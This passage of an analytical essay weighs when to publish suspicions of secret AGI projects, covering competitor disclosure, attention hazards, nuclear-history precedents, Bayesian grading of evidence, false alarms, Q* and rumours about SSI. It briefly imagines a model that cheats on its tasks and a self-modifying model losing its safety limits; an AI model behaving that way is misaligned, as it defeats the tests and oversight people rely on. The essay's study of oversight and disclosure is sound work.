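The Manhattan Project alone can't establish that rival states always find out about secret projects, especially since a project that no spy ever discovered would be less likely to become a famous example. It also employed more than 100,000 people. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to need far fewer, which is partly why he thinks it could stay secret, and a smaller staff gives foreign agencies fewer people to recruit. However, foreign agencies can now steal files by hacking, which they could not do in 1944. According to Rodriguez, security experts at major AI companies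 have told Kokotajlo that "of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP already", meaning the Chinese Communist Party. This is second-hand testimony from unnamed people, but it is directly about AI companies.

The precedent also involves states, and the commenter who raised the objection about competitors doubted that American companies spy on one another as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. OpenAI might therefore learn much more from an Anthropic disclosure than Chinese intelligence would. Another commenter replied that this matters for safety only if companies spend more on safety when their competitors are further behind. The first commenter agreed that transparency would probably increase safety spending overall, but worried that it would hurt careful companies the most, because companies that take safety seriously may also be better at keeping secrets.

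*Racing to Ruin* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its mathematical model, each advance by either of two leading firms raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. When this risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops too. The outcome then depends on trust (how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational) and transparency (how quickly each learns that the other has stopped). If trust is low, the firms race until there is a disaster. If it is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

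*Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) highlights a surprising result about intermediate trust. More transparency can make an agreement harder to reach at first, because a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for confirmation before stopping itself. If both firms wait, neither stops. More transparency helps again only when each firm can detect the other's decision very fast. The model does not cover leaked research methods, so it can't show how much rivals would gain from Kokotajlo's proposals.

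A related model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), includes a delay before others can observe a firm's new capabilities, and assumes that these capabilities create risk only after the delay. That assumption is too optimistic, because the attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test.

The fourth premise is plausible for test scores and safety cases, particularly if the rival is a state that already has spies inside the company. It is much less certain for research methods. If only one company disclosed its methods, it would help its competitors and get nothing in return, so the case for a rule that binds every company is stronger.

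### Does the argument apply to outsiders?

All four premises are about developers, who have facts that nobody else has. The engineer who suspects a rich firm because of its hires and purchases has no such facts. If the engineer writes a post about this suspicion, no researcher gets access to a model and no expert gets a safety case to read. An argument for publishing the post therefore needs a fifth premise:

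5. Speculation by outsiders leads developers to disclose more, or leads other people to prepare for what a hidden project might do.

The first half of this is doubtful when the outsider has no evidence. A firm with a secret AGI project would probably deny it, just as a firm without one would, so the engineer would learn little from the answer. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay thought that people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is happening. On this view, the public lacks a credible source, and another outsider's guess would not provide one.

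Outsiders who publish baseless suspicions might even help a company that has something to hide, because constant rumours make a true leak harder to believe. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* suggested that an AI company might arrange fake leaks to create this effect.

The second half is more promising. If an intelligence explosion takes only a few months, officials who wait for proof will have no time to prepare, so somebody has to discuss the possibility before there is any evidence that it is happening. In 17 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

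Such speculation can reach people in power. AI 2027, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and others, imagines a company that automates its own research while the public knows little about it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027. He may not have acted on it, and Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, which gave readers a reason to take the scenario seriously that the engineer's readers would not have. But AI 2027 did not accuse any real firm of having a secret project, so its usefulness did not depend on whether one existed.

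Kokotajlo's first recommendation is that chief executives say publicly that a secret intelligence explosion, if possible at all, would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to carry one out. The engineer could ask the suspected firm to make the same promise without claiming to know anything about its research. If the firm has no such project, the request does it little harm. If it makes the promise, its employees will know that a secret project would break it.

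The fifth premise is reasonable for scenarios and questions of this kind, but weak for an accusation made against a named firm without evidence. The case for openness by developers does not strengthen it in that case.

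## The argument for keeping quiet

A warning can do harm even when it is true. Competitors may learn from it that something is worth building, the developer may hide more of its work, and the public may turn against AGI research in general, including attempts to make it safe. A false alarm also leads people to ignore later warnings. People who argue for silence usually have just one of these harms in mind, and the evidence is much stronger for some of the harms than for others.

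### Telling rivals what to build

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "attention hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011), arguing that pointing to a dangerous idea can add to the risk even if the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options and must search for a good one, so experts who worry aloud about one option shorten the search. For example, if defenders talk mostly about viruses, an attacker may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives. Sometimes a capable team only needs to learn that something is possible, because it can work out the details itself.

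Warning the public about an AI project could prompt someone else to try to build the same dangerous system. This risk justifies silence only if someone who hears the warning is able to build the system and isn't already trying as hard as possible. The extra effort must also create more danger than the warning prevents.

Bostrom discusses only true information, but a warning about an unknown project often mixes true and false claims. A rival who hears that "this firm is close to building AGI" could act on the belief that AGI is feasible, which may be true, or on the belief that the firm is near it, which may be false.

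### The German bomb

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes others to split. He saw that it might make a bomb possible and kept the idea secret for six years. Meanwhile, scientists in Germany split the uranium atom, and Szilard, a Jewish refugee from Europe, feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had largely drafted. It said that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and asked the government to keep in touch with physicists and help speed up their experiments.

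The letter's evidence about Germany was as slight as the engineer's evidence about the rich firm. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments.

In *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Belfield (2022) traces what followed. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme on 9 October 1941, and in its peak year it cost 0.4% of American GDP. In June 1942, before the Americans had produced a chain reaction, Hitler decided against a comparable effort. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the materials and workers. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also couldn't guarantee that a nuclear reaction would not ignite the atmosphere. The Americans carried on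 and dropped two bombs on Japan three months after Germany had surrendered.

Belfield concludes that the scientists mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. A peacetime government would have found the cost hard to justify, and the Soviet Union could test its own bomb in 1949 only because it had spied so successfully on the American project. This fits Bostrom's point about military research that a country already far ahead can end up worse off by inventing the next weapon early, because its secrets leak and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner.

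The letter probably mattered less than the usual story suggests. Roosevelt didn't approve the project until more than two years later, and in that time a British committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, which did much to persuade Washington. But the British work was also started by refugee physicists who feared a German bomb, so fear of Germany was an important cause of the American project even if the letter was not.

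The scientists may also have been right to give the warning, since Germany did have a nuclear research programme and nobody in 1939 could know what Hitler would decide three years later. The more obvious failure came once there was good evidence, by late 1944, that the German effort had stopped. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project for that reason, but hardly anyone else did. In July 1945, weeks before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima, Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned the government to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and asked President Truman to make the decision personally.

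The letter was also private. An attention hazard requires only one listener with enough money and power, so the engineer can't avoid it just by writing to an official instead of the public.

Mistaken fears also sped up the missile race. In 1957 the Gaither Report told the US government that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. An intelligence estimate in June 1961 found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, against about 40 American ones. Belfield thinks the mistake brought the build-up forward by about five years. In the 1970s the Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme, at least partly because it assumed that the Americans were secretly doing the same. The suspicion persisted even though President Nixon had truthfully announced the end of the American programme in 1969.

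Belfield chose these cases because they were mistakes, so they can't show how often such fears are mistaken. He also mentions the opposite error, when American officials thought the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) accepts that some crash programmes are justified, and recommends gathering as much intelligence as possible about a rival's abilities and intentions. Governments can do that far better than the engineer.

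### The worry about Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping the development of AI was almost certainly impossible. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", organised through a non-profit. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation, and in December they launched OpenAI.

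*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows how much the founders thought about Google. In November Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google or Facebook was spending. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had offered each of them a salary of $175,000, and the next day it added $100,000.

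In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and wanted OpenAI to have a high sense of urgency. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

These people worried about safety. Altman's June 2015 plan made safety a "first-class requirement", and in an email that November, since published by OpenAI, he proposed requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Belfield warned in a 2022 essay that well-meaning people who care about AI safety may one day support a crash programme because they think an opponent has more than a 10% chance of reaching AGI first. He expected the opponent to be China, but Musk's email already came close to this description, with Google as the opponent.

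Musk has given more than one account of why he helped found OpenAI. In his lawsuit against the company, he testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent in 2015 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also repeated a story that OpenAI wouldn't exist if Google's co-founder Larry Page had not called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who cares more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI. Musk had an obvious interest in presenting his motives well. The verdict did not settle what they were, because the jury found that he had sued too late, as The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports. The emails are better evidence, since he and Altman wrote them at the time.

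In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. He said that this and Anthropic's later departure from OpenAI had "accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention" (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026, interview transcript).

The emails leave little doubt that fear of one company's lead helped create a competitor. It is harder to say how much this sped up AI. Altman believed somebody would build AI anyway, and Google was already spending heavily. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies of 2026, both exist because of that decision, so it probably made some difference.

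Google's lead was real, unlike Germany's supposed lead in building the bomb, so even an accurate warning can help start a race. But an outsider's blog post speculating about Google's purchases would have told Altman and Musk nothing new, because Google had bought DeepMind openly and Musk knew Page personally.

### Driving projects into hiding

In 2012 the AI start-up Vicarious raised $15 million, and *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a LessWrong thread, began with a calculation. If investors put $450 million into similar AGI projects over ten years and a third of it went to basic research, that third would pay for about 1,500 person-years of work, with little incentive to make the results safe. The author admitted to being "very scared". One reply estimated that AI researchers were already doing at least 10,000 person-years of work every year, but another participant objected that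 most of this had little to do with AGI.

Someone then asked how close AGI would have to be before readers thought sabotage was a good idea. One participant opposed endorsing crime in general, and others objected on practical grounds. They argued that nobody could tell in advance which of thousands of ambitious projects would work, and that researchers who knew their own system was unfriendly would not build it. Saboteurs would therefore have to stop every project indefinitely. One commenter added that researchers who feared sabotage would continue in private, and that their opponents would relax once they saw nothing to oppose. The commenter also argued that the public would side with the victims and might see everyone who warned about AGI as a terrorist.

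The discussion itself did some of this damage. One reader wrote that such comments strengthened a suspicion that LessWrong was "home to some crazy dangerous doomsday cult", though the reader still thought this unlikely. Another said they would probably leave if the attitude spread.

One participant objected that sabotage could stop a single project just before completion, in which case it wouldn't matter whether it deterred anyone else. But this assumes that the saboteurs know which project to stop, and the others thought nobody would know that.

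The thread's main alternative to sabotage was publicity. One participant proposed that volunteers in business suits, covered in happy-face stickers, ask strangers whether they had seen a robot that was trying to make them happy, and hand out pamphlets about AGI safety. The participant hoped that a company without a safety plan would face a public relations disaster and that investors would stay away, and also suggested persuading programmers to refuse unsafe work.

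Publicity could also make companies more secretive. A company that expects protests or nervous investors has a reason to say less, and Kokotajlo expects public anger to be one reason a company would hide AGI. But bad press is much less frightening than sabotage, and a company that conceals its existence can't openly recruit staff or announce its investors the way Vicarious did.

Concern about safety can also reduce openness without any public pressure. In January 2016 someone wrote privately to Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, replied that if AI improved very suddenly, openness could help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build an unsafe system. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He still favoured sharing everything in the short term because it helped with recruitment.

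Publicity is more likely to reduce what outsiders learn about undisclosed models than about covert projects, which are already hidden, or stealth labs such as SSI, which already publish very little. Most of what outsiders know about undisclosed models comes from companies that chose to share it. METR, for example, could test internal models only because four companies volunteered. If journalists criticised whichever company admitted the most, others would learn to admit less. Critics can reduce this effect by complaining at least as loudly about companies that refuse to be tested.

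Some other proposals from 2012 would have caused the problem that Bostrom describes. One was to patent every possible AGI design and refuse to license any of them. The participant who suggested this recognised that patents publish the ideas they protect, and that owning them would attract hackers. Another proposal was to threaten developers with a free, open-source competitor, which 100,000 programmers would promise to build if a company neglected safety. Its author admitted that the programmers might have to rush. OpenAI's founders tried something similar three years later, with a non-profit that planned to give its research away, and they felt pressure to rush within months.

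### Whether the public would consent

*Self-improving AGI*, the 2011 LessWrong essay, presents a case for silence from the developer's point of view. Its author wanted people to build friendly AGI and feared that the public would stop them. An addition from 8 July 2011 sets out the argument in numbered steps, which amount to this:

1. Either the general public decides whether to build AGI, or experts decide without it.
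2. If the public decides, supporters must explain AGI to people all over the world and persuade a majority.
3. They can't do this, because most people are not rational enough.
4. Experts should therefore decide, and public opinion matters only because it can help or hinder them.
5. Most people would object if they knew the details, so developers should keep at least some of them secret.

The author favoured a "semi-covert international effort", modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would claim to be working on roughly human-level AI without mentioning that the system could improve itself. This was advice for the future. In 2011 outreach seemed harmless, because people who disliked the idea of AGI thought it was too remote to oppose. The author expected to reconsider in perhaps a decade.

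The evidence for the third step came mostly from religion. The author cited polls showing that the share of Americans who believed in creationism fell only from 45% to 40% in thirty years. A participant who lived in Europe and the Middle East replied that religion was losing ground there, and that a long public debate could change minds. Someone else proposed that communities elect representatives, so that only a small group would need to understand the subject. The author answered that elections favour persuasive people.

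The third step also assumes that a rational person would say yes. But the essay says that most possible AGIs would destroy humanity if their builders did not know what they were doing. A voter who believed this and doubted the builders' competence could reasonably vote no, whatever polls show about creationism.

The plan depended on nobody finding out. One reply argued that if the public got even a hint that a project had lied about its system, people would stop trusting its other claims. The same participant added that the essay would make its author a liability to any future AGI project, since people would have less reason to believe that the project was really open. The author agreed that secrecy had drawbacks, and said the backlash would be "absolutely fatal" if someone leaked that a supposedly human-level AI could improve itself. That is a serious weakness in a project that would involve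 scientists from many countries.

Others who replied questioned whether developers should avoid interference at all. One suggested it might be better for people to know about AGI and forbid it, or watch it very closely, than for some group to build it in obscurity and botch it. Another welcomed even the "anti-AI crazies", because political pressure would slow down careless developers.

Developers who are sure their own system is safe have reason to fear public hostility, but the engineer suspects someone else's system and might be glad if the public stopped it. Hostility could still hurt the engineer's cause by stopping the wrong projects. As one participant pointed out, people who oppose openly declared attempts at friendly AI have to consider whether they would prefer that only secret attempts remain.

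People also have a claim to a say in something that could kill them, even if they might decide unwisely. The 2011 essay presents only two options, a worldwide vote or a decision by experts, but a legislature can require inspections or forbid particular experiments without either. The public cannot have a say, and a legislature cannot impose such rules, if the experts conceal what they are building.

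The author foresaw that people would take AGI more seriously, but developers have not needed to hide what they want to build. SSI has raised billions of dollars while openly aiming to build superintelligence, even though the world's population has not consented to it.

### What the risks depend on now

How much harm a warning does depends on what it contains.

| What a speaker does | Rivals | The developer | The public |
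|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses AGI risk in general | Learn almost nothing | Has little new reason to hide | May turn against the whole field |
| Says that a named firm is close to AGI | May speed up to catch it | May disclose less | May turn against that firm |
| Describes a promising technique | May copy it | May publish less research | Mostly ignores the details |

In 2011, a stranger who read about AGI risk might conceivably have decided to build AGI. By 2026, the companies and governments most able to build it had known about it for years. Bostrom warns that an idea can do more harm even after it is public, because further discussion makes it more prominent, but one more article about AGI in general hardly has that effect. He also notes that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, because people assume that a secret must be valuable. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried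 to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by his account, it became a bestseller. General discussion is more likely to provoke public hostility than to inspire someone to build AGI, and that hostility may be a benefit for someone who wants more oversight.

Naming a firm is riskier, though less risky than it used to be. The leading companies already compete intensely and advertise their own progress, as OpenAI did when it announced an automated research intern. A rumour from the engineer would add little to this competition. A credible report that an unknown project had taken a large lead could matter much more, especially if it reached a government that, like Roosevelt's in 1939, had not yet started a crash programme.

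The case for silence is strongest when a warning would reveal a technique. Leading companies have the staff and chips to test a new idea quickly, and a useful hint can help them even if the firm it came from turns out to be harmless. But a warning rarely needs to describe the technique. An engineer who worked out a stealth lab's method from its hires could leave the method out and still point out that no independent person had checked the lab's work.

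## When a suspicion is strong enough to publish

Suppose the engineer has decided to leave out every technical detail. Whether the suspicion about the rich firm is strong enough to publish then depends on how good the evidence is, what a correct warning would achieve, and what harm a mistaken one would do.

### Grades of evidence

Evidence supports a suspicion only if it would be less likely to turn up were the suspicion false. The *likelihood ratio* measures this: it is the chance of seeing the evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the suspicion is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, then gives the new odds:

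new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the engineer initially thinks there is a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49, that the firm has a hidden and dangerous AGI project. The engineer then hears a rumour of one, and thinks the rumour is three times as likely if the project exists as if it doesn't. The odds rise to 3 to 49, a probability of about 6%. The rumour has nearly tripled the probability, but the project still very probably doesn't exist.

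The likelihood ratios in this table are invented, to give an idea of scale.

| Evidence | Example | Innocent explanation | Likelihood ratio | A 2% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive and money | The firm is rich and would profit from AGI | So would every other rich technology firm | 1.5 | 3% |
| Rumour | A friend of a friend has heard of a secret team | People exaggerate and repeat one another | 3 | 6% |
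| Indirect signs | Researchers stop publishing, and the firm orders more chips than its products seem to need | A new product | 5 | 9% |
| Testimony | A named employee describes the project | The employee misunderstood it or holds a grudge | 20 | 29% |
| Documents | Logs or internal papers that others can authenticate | Someone forged them or left out the context | 200 | 80% |

The order is only a rule of thumb, since a good satellite photograph can be stronger evidence than a confused employee's account. But it explains why the engineer's case is so weak. A rich firm with a reason to want AGI would have both the money and the reason even without a secret project.

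Rumours are also easy to count twice. Three independent rumours, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have a combined ratio of 27 and raise the engineer's 2% to about 36%. If all three people heard the story from the same podcast, the engineer has one rumour and should stay at 6%. Online, the engineer often can't tell which has happened.

Indirect signs are weak partly because a firm can easily explain them. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* describes a hypothetical company that replaces many of its researchers with AI systems. The departures might suggest that something has changed, but the company could say it wanted a smaller, more talented team. It could also keep a powerful model from customers and say that the model cheats on its tasks and needs more work, which might be true.

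Testimony and documents have limits too. A genuine memo that says "we are close to AGI" proves only that somebody at the firm believed this or wanted a colleague to believe it. The post on secret intelligence explosions expresses slightly more hope that the public would take seriously a claim that an AI system had already caused real-world harm. A victim outside the company can usually confirm such a claim.

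### A rule for deciding

Let *p* be the probability that the suspicion is true. If it is true, speaking brings a gain *G*, for example because officials inspect the project, but it also adds a risk *R* by making rivals race harder. If the suspicion is false, speaking causes a false alarm, which costs *F*. On average, speaking does more good than silence if

*p*(*G* − *R*) > (1 − *p*)*F*

When *G* is larger than *R*, this is equivalent to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *G* − *R*). The numbers below are also invented, because nobody knows the real values. The last column gives the likelihood ratio the engineer's evidence would need to raise a 2% suspicion to the threshold.

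| Gain if true (*G*) | Race risk (*R*) | Cost of a false alarm (*F*) | Speak if *p* exceeds | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 11% | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 25% | 16 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 33% | 25 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Never | None is enough |

In the first row, 10 − 2 = 8, so the threshold is 1/9, or 11%, and the engineer's 6% is below it. Halving the gain more than doubles the threshold because the race risk stays the same and offsets a larger share of the smaller gain.

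In the last row, the warning does more harm than good even if it is true, so better evidence for the suspicion can't justify publishing it. An engineer in this position should look for a different way to act.

The rule counts race risk only when the suspicion is true, but a false warning can also start a race, as American fears about Soviet missiles did in 1957. *F* has to include that harm. If the engineer's mistaken post could persuade a government to begin a crash programme, *F* might be much larger than 1, which is why the third row uses 4.

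The rule is still useful without real numbers, because it shows what two people disagree about. Both may think the firm probably has a secret project, but one may think publicity would only alarm its competitors. More evidence about the firm would not settle that disagreement.

### What a false alarm costs

In Aesop's fable, the villagers ignore the boy's true warning because the earlier ones were false. Researchers have looked for this effect in tornado warnings, which are a good test because the United States issues many and about three quarters are false alarms.

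In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share (a fairly large but not unusual difference between areas) was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

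Other researchers have found less reason to worry about false alarms. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and reported in 2019 that residents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they were. The false alarm rate in a county was unrelated to what its residents guessed the rate was, and to how they said they responded to warnings. People who thought false alarms were common were actually more likely to say they took shelter.

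In 2015, Joseph Trainor and colleagues had found something in between. Residents of counties with many false alarms were less likely to take protective action, even though they couldn't say how often their local warnings were wrong. Perhaps people learn from false alarms without keeping count.

The casualty figures deserve the most weight because deaths are a better measure than people's memories of what they did. But areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the economists could not measure, and the surveys with contrary results are large. The safest reading is that false alarms moderately reduce people's response to later warnings, and that people tolerate a surprising number of them.

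The implications for AI are less clear. Tornado warnings come from one agency, and everybody knows within the hour whether there was a tornado. A warning about a hidden project can stay unresolved for years, so a false one may never be exposed. But people don't distinguish carefully between the many individuals who warn about AI, and the engineer's mistake could make them doubt an employee who later tells the truth. Most of that harm would fall on someone else, so the engineer could easily underestimate it. An *F* of zero is certainly wrong, but these studies don't support the idea that one mistaken post would destroy public trust.

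### When many people have the same suspicion

The engineer is probably not the only person who has noticed the firm's purchases. In 2016 Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg published a model of what goes wrong when each member of a group can act alone, a problem they called the *unilateralist's curse*.

In the model, an action has the same true value for everyone. Each person estimates that value with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose publishing a warning would do harm, and ten people each have a 10% chance of thinking it would help. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one of them publishes. With fifty people, it is more than 99%. The group errs far more often than any one member because the person who most overestimates the value of publishing decides for everyone.

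In 1939, Leo Szilard asked other physicists not to publish experiments that showed whether a chain reaction was possible, and Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway in April. That month, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about nuclear explosives.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity". Under it, people should talk to others who could take the same action, and give weight to their judgement, before acting alone. If they can't talk, each should consider what it would mean to be the only one who wants to go ahead. In the example, each of the ten would have to cut their own chance of error from 10% to about 1% to bring the chance that at least one of them errs down to 10%.

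One objection to applying this calculation to warnings is that it assumes people make independent mistakes. If all ten have read the same misleading blog post, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that somebody speaks could be as low as 10%. Such a group is less likely to raise a false alarm, but second opinions from its members are also less useful.

Letting each person decide alone whether to warn the public also makes true warnings more likely. If the danger is real and each of ten people has only a 10% chance of recognising it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will raise the alarm. Requiring a majority to agree first would prevent almost all such warnings. This matters most with hidden projects, where people with no evidence will usually outnumber the few who have good evidence.

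The model also leaves out the personal risks of speaking. An employee may lose a job or face a lawsuit, and even an outsider may look foolish. These risks make people speak less often than they should, so they offset the curse and may outweigh it. Employees face far greater risks than someone who posts under a pseudonym, so the curse is mainly a problem among outsiders with weak evidence.

The engineer should therefore show the evidence to two or three well-informed people before publishing. If they know the same facts, their doubts are strong evidence against the suspicion. Silence from everyone else is weaker evidence, because others may have their own reasons for not speaking.

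### "Baseless insinuations"

A forum dispute in 2013 was about whether warnings about named projects were honest. One participant accused the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on making AGI safe, of "liberal baseless insinuations" that its competitors would destroy the world. The participant cited the sentence "If Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die," which referred to a small AGI company led by the researcher Ben Goertzel.

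Someone replying on MIRI's behalf said there was nothing special about Goertzel. They said AGI would be an incredibly powerful weapon and incredibly difficult to make friendly, and that MIRI had argued this over hundreds of pages, with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* still to come. In their view, this was no more mudslinging than Szilard pointing out that nuclear chain reactions could be used for destruction as well as for power plants.

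The critic agreed that the stakes were high, and thought this was why competitors would use unfair tactics. The operating system market had also created great concentrations of power, and predatory companies had spread so much fear and doubt about their rivals that, in the critic's view, they set much of the industry back many years.

"Baseless" was unfair, since MIRI had published its reasons. But those reasons applied to any AGI whose builders had not solved the problem of making it safe, so they gave no grounds for singling out Novamente, a point nearly conceded in the reply. The sentence about Novamente was also conditional, and a small company was very unlikely to build AGI first. Naming it could prevent little harm, so *G* was low, while Goertzel was harmed by being described as someone who might kill everyone. MIRI had a duty to make the general argument if it believed it, but the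 argument did not require naming a company.

In the same discussion, one participant dismissed a rumour as "classified information about supposedly leaked classified information". Another replied that it wasn't so secret to anyone who knew Google employees who took part in the company's regular staff meetings. That may have been true, but a reader who knew no such employees had no more evidence than before.

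### Q*

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and within five days the company had agreed to his return. On 22 November Reuters reported that before the dismissal several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Some at the company thought that a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") might be a breakthrough towards AGI. It could solve certain mathematical problems, though only at the level of schoolchildren.

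Reuters had two anonymous sources and had not seen the letter. That is better evidence than a rumour, because reporters know who their anonymous sources are and can judge whether those sources would know, but it is much weaker than a document. The Verge soon reported that, according to its own source, the board had never received such a letter.

The story combined three claims, and they fared differently:

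- OpenAI had made an important advance in mathematical reasoning. This was true. Reuters reported in July 2024 that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released the result as o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It solved 83% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where OpenAI's previous model had managed 13%.
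- The discovery could threaten humanity. Nothing about the 2023 system supported this, although the line of research behind it has since produced far more capable models.
- The letter contributed to Altman's dismissal. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that the decision did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of this review.

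Assigning a single *p* to the whole story would have been a mistake, whether *p* was high or low. People who believed all of it expected AGI at any moment, while people who dismissed it as gossip missed early news of the method that leading companies adopted over the next two years.

Reporting the first claim was reasonable under the decision rule, because it was probably true and helped outsiders understand where research was going. Reporting it probably added little race risk, since Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said at the time that nearly every top lab was already working on this kind of planning. The claim about humanity needed far stronger evidence than two people's account of a letter. An outsider could have written about Q* responsibly by saying that OpenAI seemed to have an undisclosed model with new abilities in mathematics, and asking who outside the company had tested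 it.

### The August rumours

In early August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides owns part of SSI, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August, Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just been given access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He didn't say whose it was. Later that day, the commentator Andrew Curran passed on a rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it. Curran said he had not verified the rumour.

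The next morning, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 connected these clues in *Ilya新模型要来了？* ("Is Ilya's new model coming?", 2026). Andreessen Horowitz had invested in SSI, so Casado might well get early access. Ilya Sutskever had said in interviews that he wanted an AI system resembling a bright fifteen-year-old, who doesn't know every job but can learn one. The outlet acknowledged that Casado had given no test results and that the breakthrough was unconfirmed, but said the scattered clues all pointed to SSI.

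That evening, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the launch would come by early the following week, and that some experts thought SSI had already launched the model in secret. It quoted a researcher at the University of Toronto, where Sutskever earned his doctorate, who had tried a model from an anonymous company and marvelled that it knew everything he himself had written in fifteen years. Although Sutskever had said nothing, the article then described SSI's "apparent solution", in which the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, would change as it read a document.

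None of the people who had used a new model said it was SSI's. Baker had named SSI, but he had spoken about a release date, and he stood to gain financially from excitement about the company. The link between SSI and continual learning was a guess based on Sutskever's interviews. The only confirmed news was the deal NVIDIA had announced in July.

No launch followed. In August, FutureSearch had given SSI a 38% chance of showing the public anything before the end of the year. If it would have said 10% without the rumours, a figure invented for illustration, then it treated the rumours as about five and a half times as likely if a release was coming as if one was not. That was defensible, since an investor had named a month. By 14 November it had lowered its estimate to 5%, and FutureSearch (2026) noted that SSI had posted nothing on its news page since the Nvidia deal.

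The missed date shows that Baker was wrong about the timing or that SSI changed its plans. It is weak evidence about whether SSI has found a way to make models learn continually, because a stealth lab can keep a breakthrough secret. Anyone who warned in August that SSI had built a dangerous new kind of model still wouldn't know whether they were right.

The rumours supported no single conclusion about safety. Globes reported that experts thought the new method should make the model safer, while 机器之心 pointed out that a model that changes itself too quickly may lose its safety limits unpredictably. That worry is serious because a company's pre-release tests may not apply to a model that has since changed. An outsider could have explained this in August without mentioning SSI, and the explanation would be just as useful now.

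### How to speak

These cases suggest that the engineer should try changing the claim before giving up on it. The claim that the firm is secretly building dangerous AGI has a probability of about 6%. The engineer could instead report, after checking each fact, that the firm has hired several leading researchers, that they have stopped publishing, and that the firm has not said who checks their work. A true statement can still mislead or help rivals, but it carries almost no risk of a false alarm. This one also criticises a practice that the firm could change, whereas calling its executives reckless invites a quarrel about their characters and perhaps a libel suit.

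Asking the firm first takes little effort. A denial would prove nothing about a secret project, but the firm might answer a narrower question, such as what the robotics companies are for, in a way that the engineer can check. Security researchers already work like this. Google's Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before publishing the details. The engineer could allow two or three weeks and then report the answer, or the lack of one. Asking first is a bad idea for an employee who fears retaliation, or for anyone who thinks the firm would destroy evidence.

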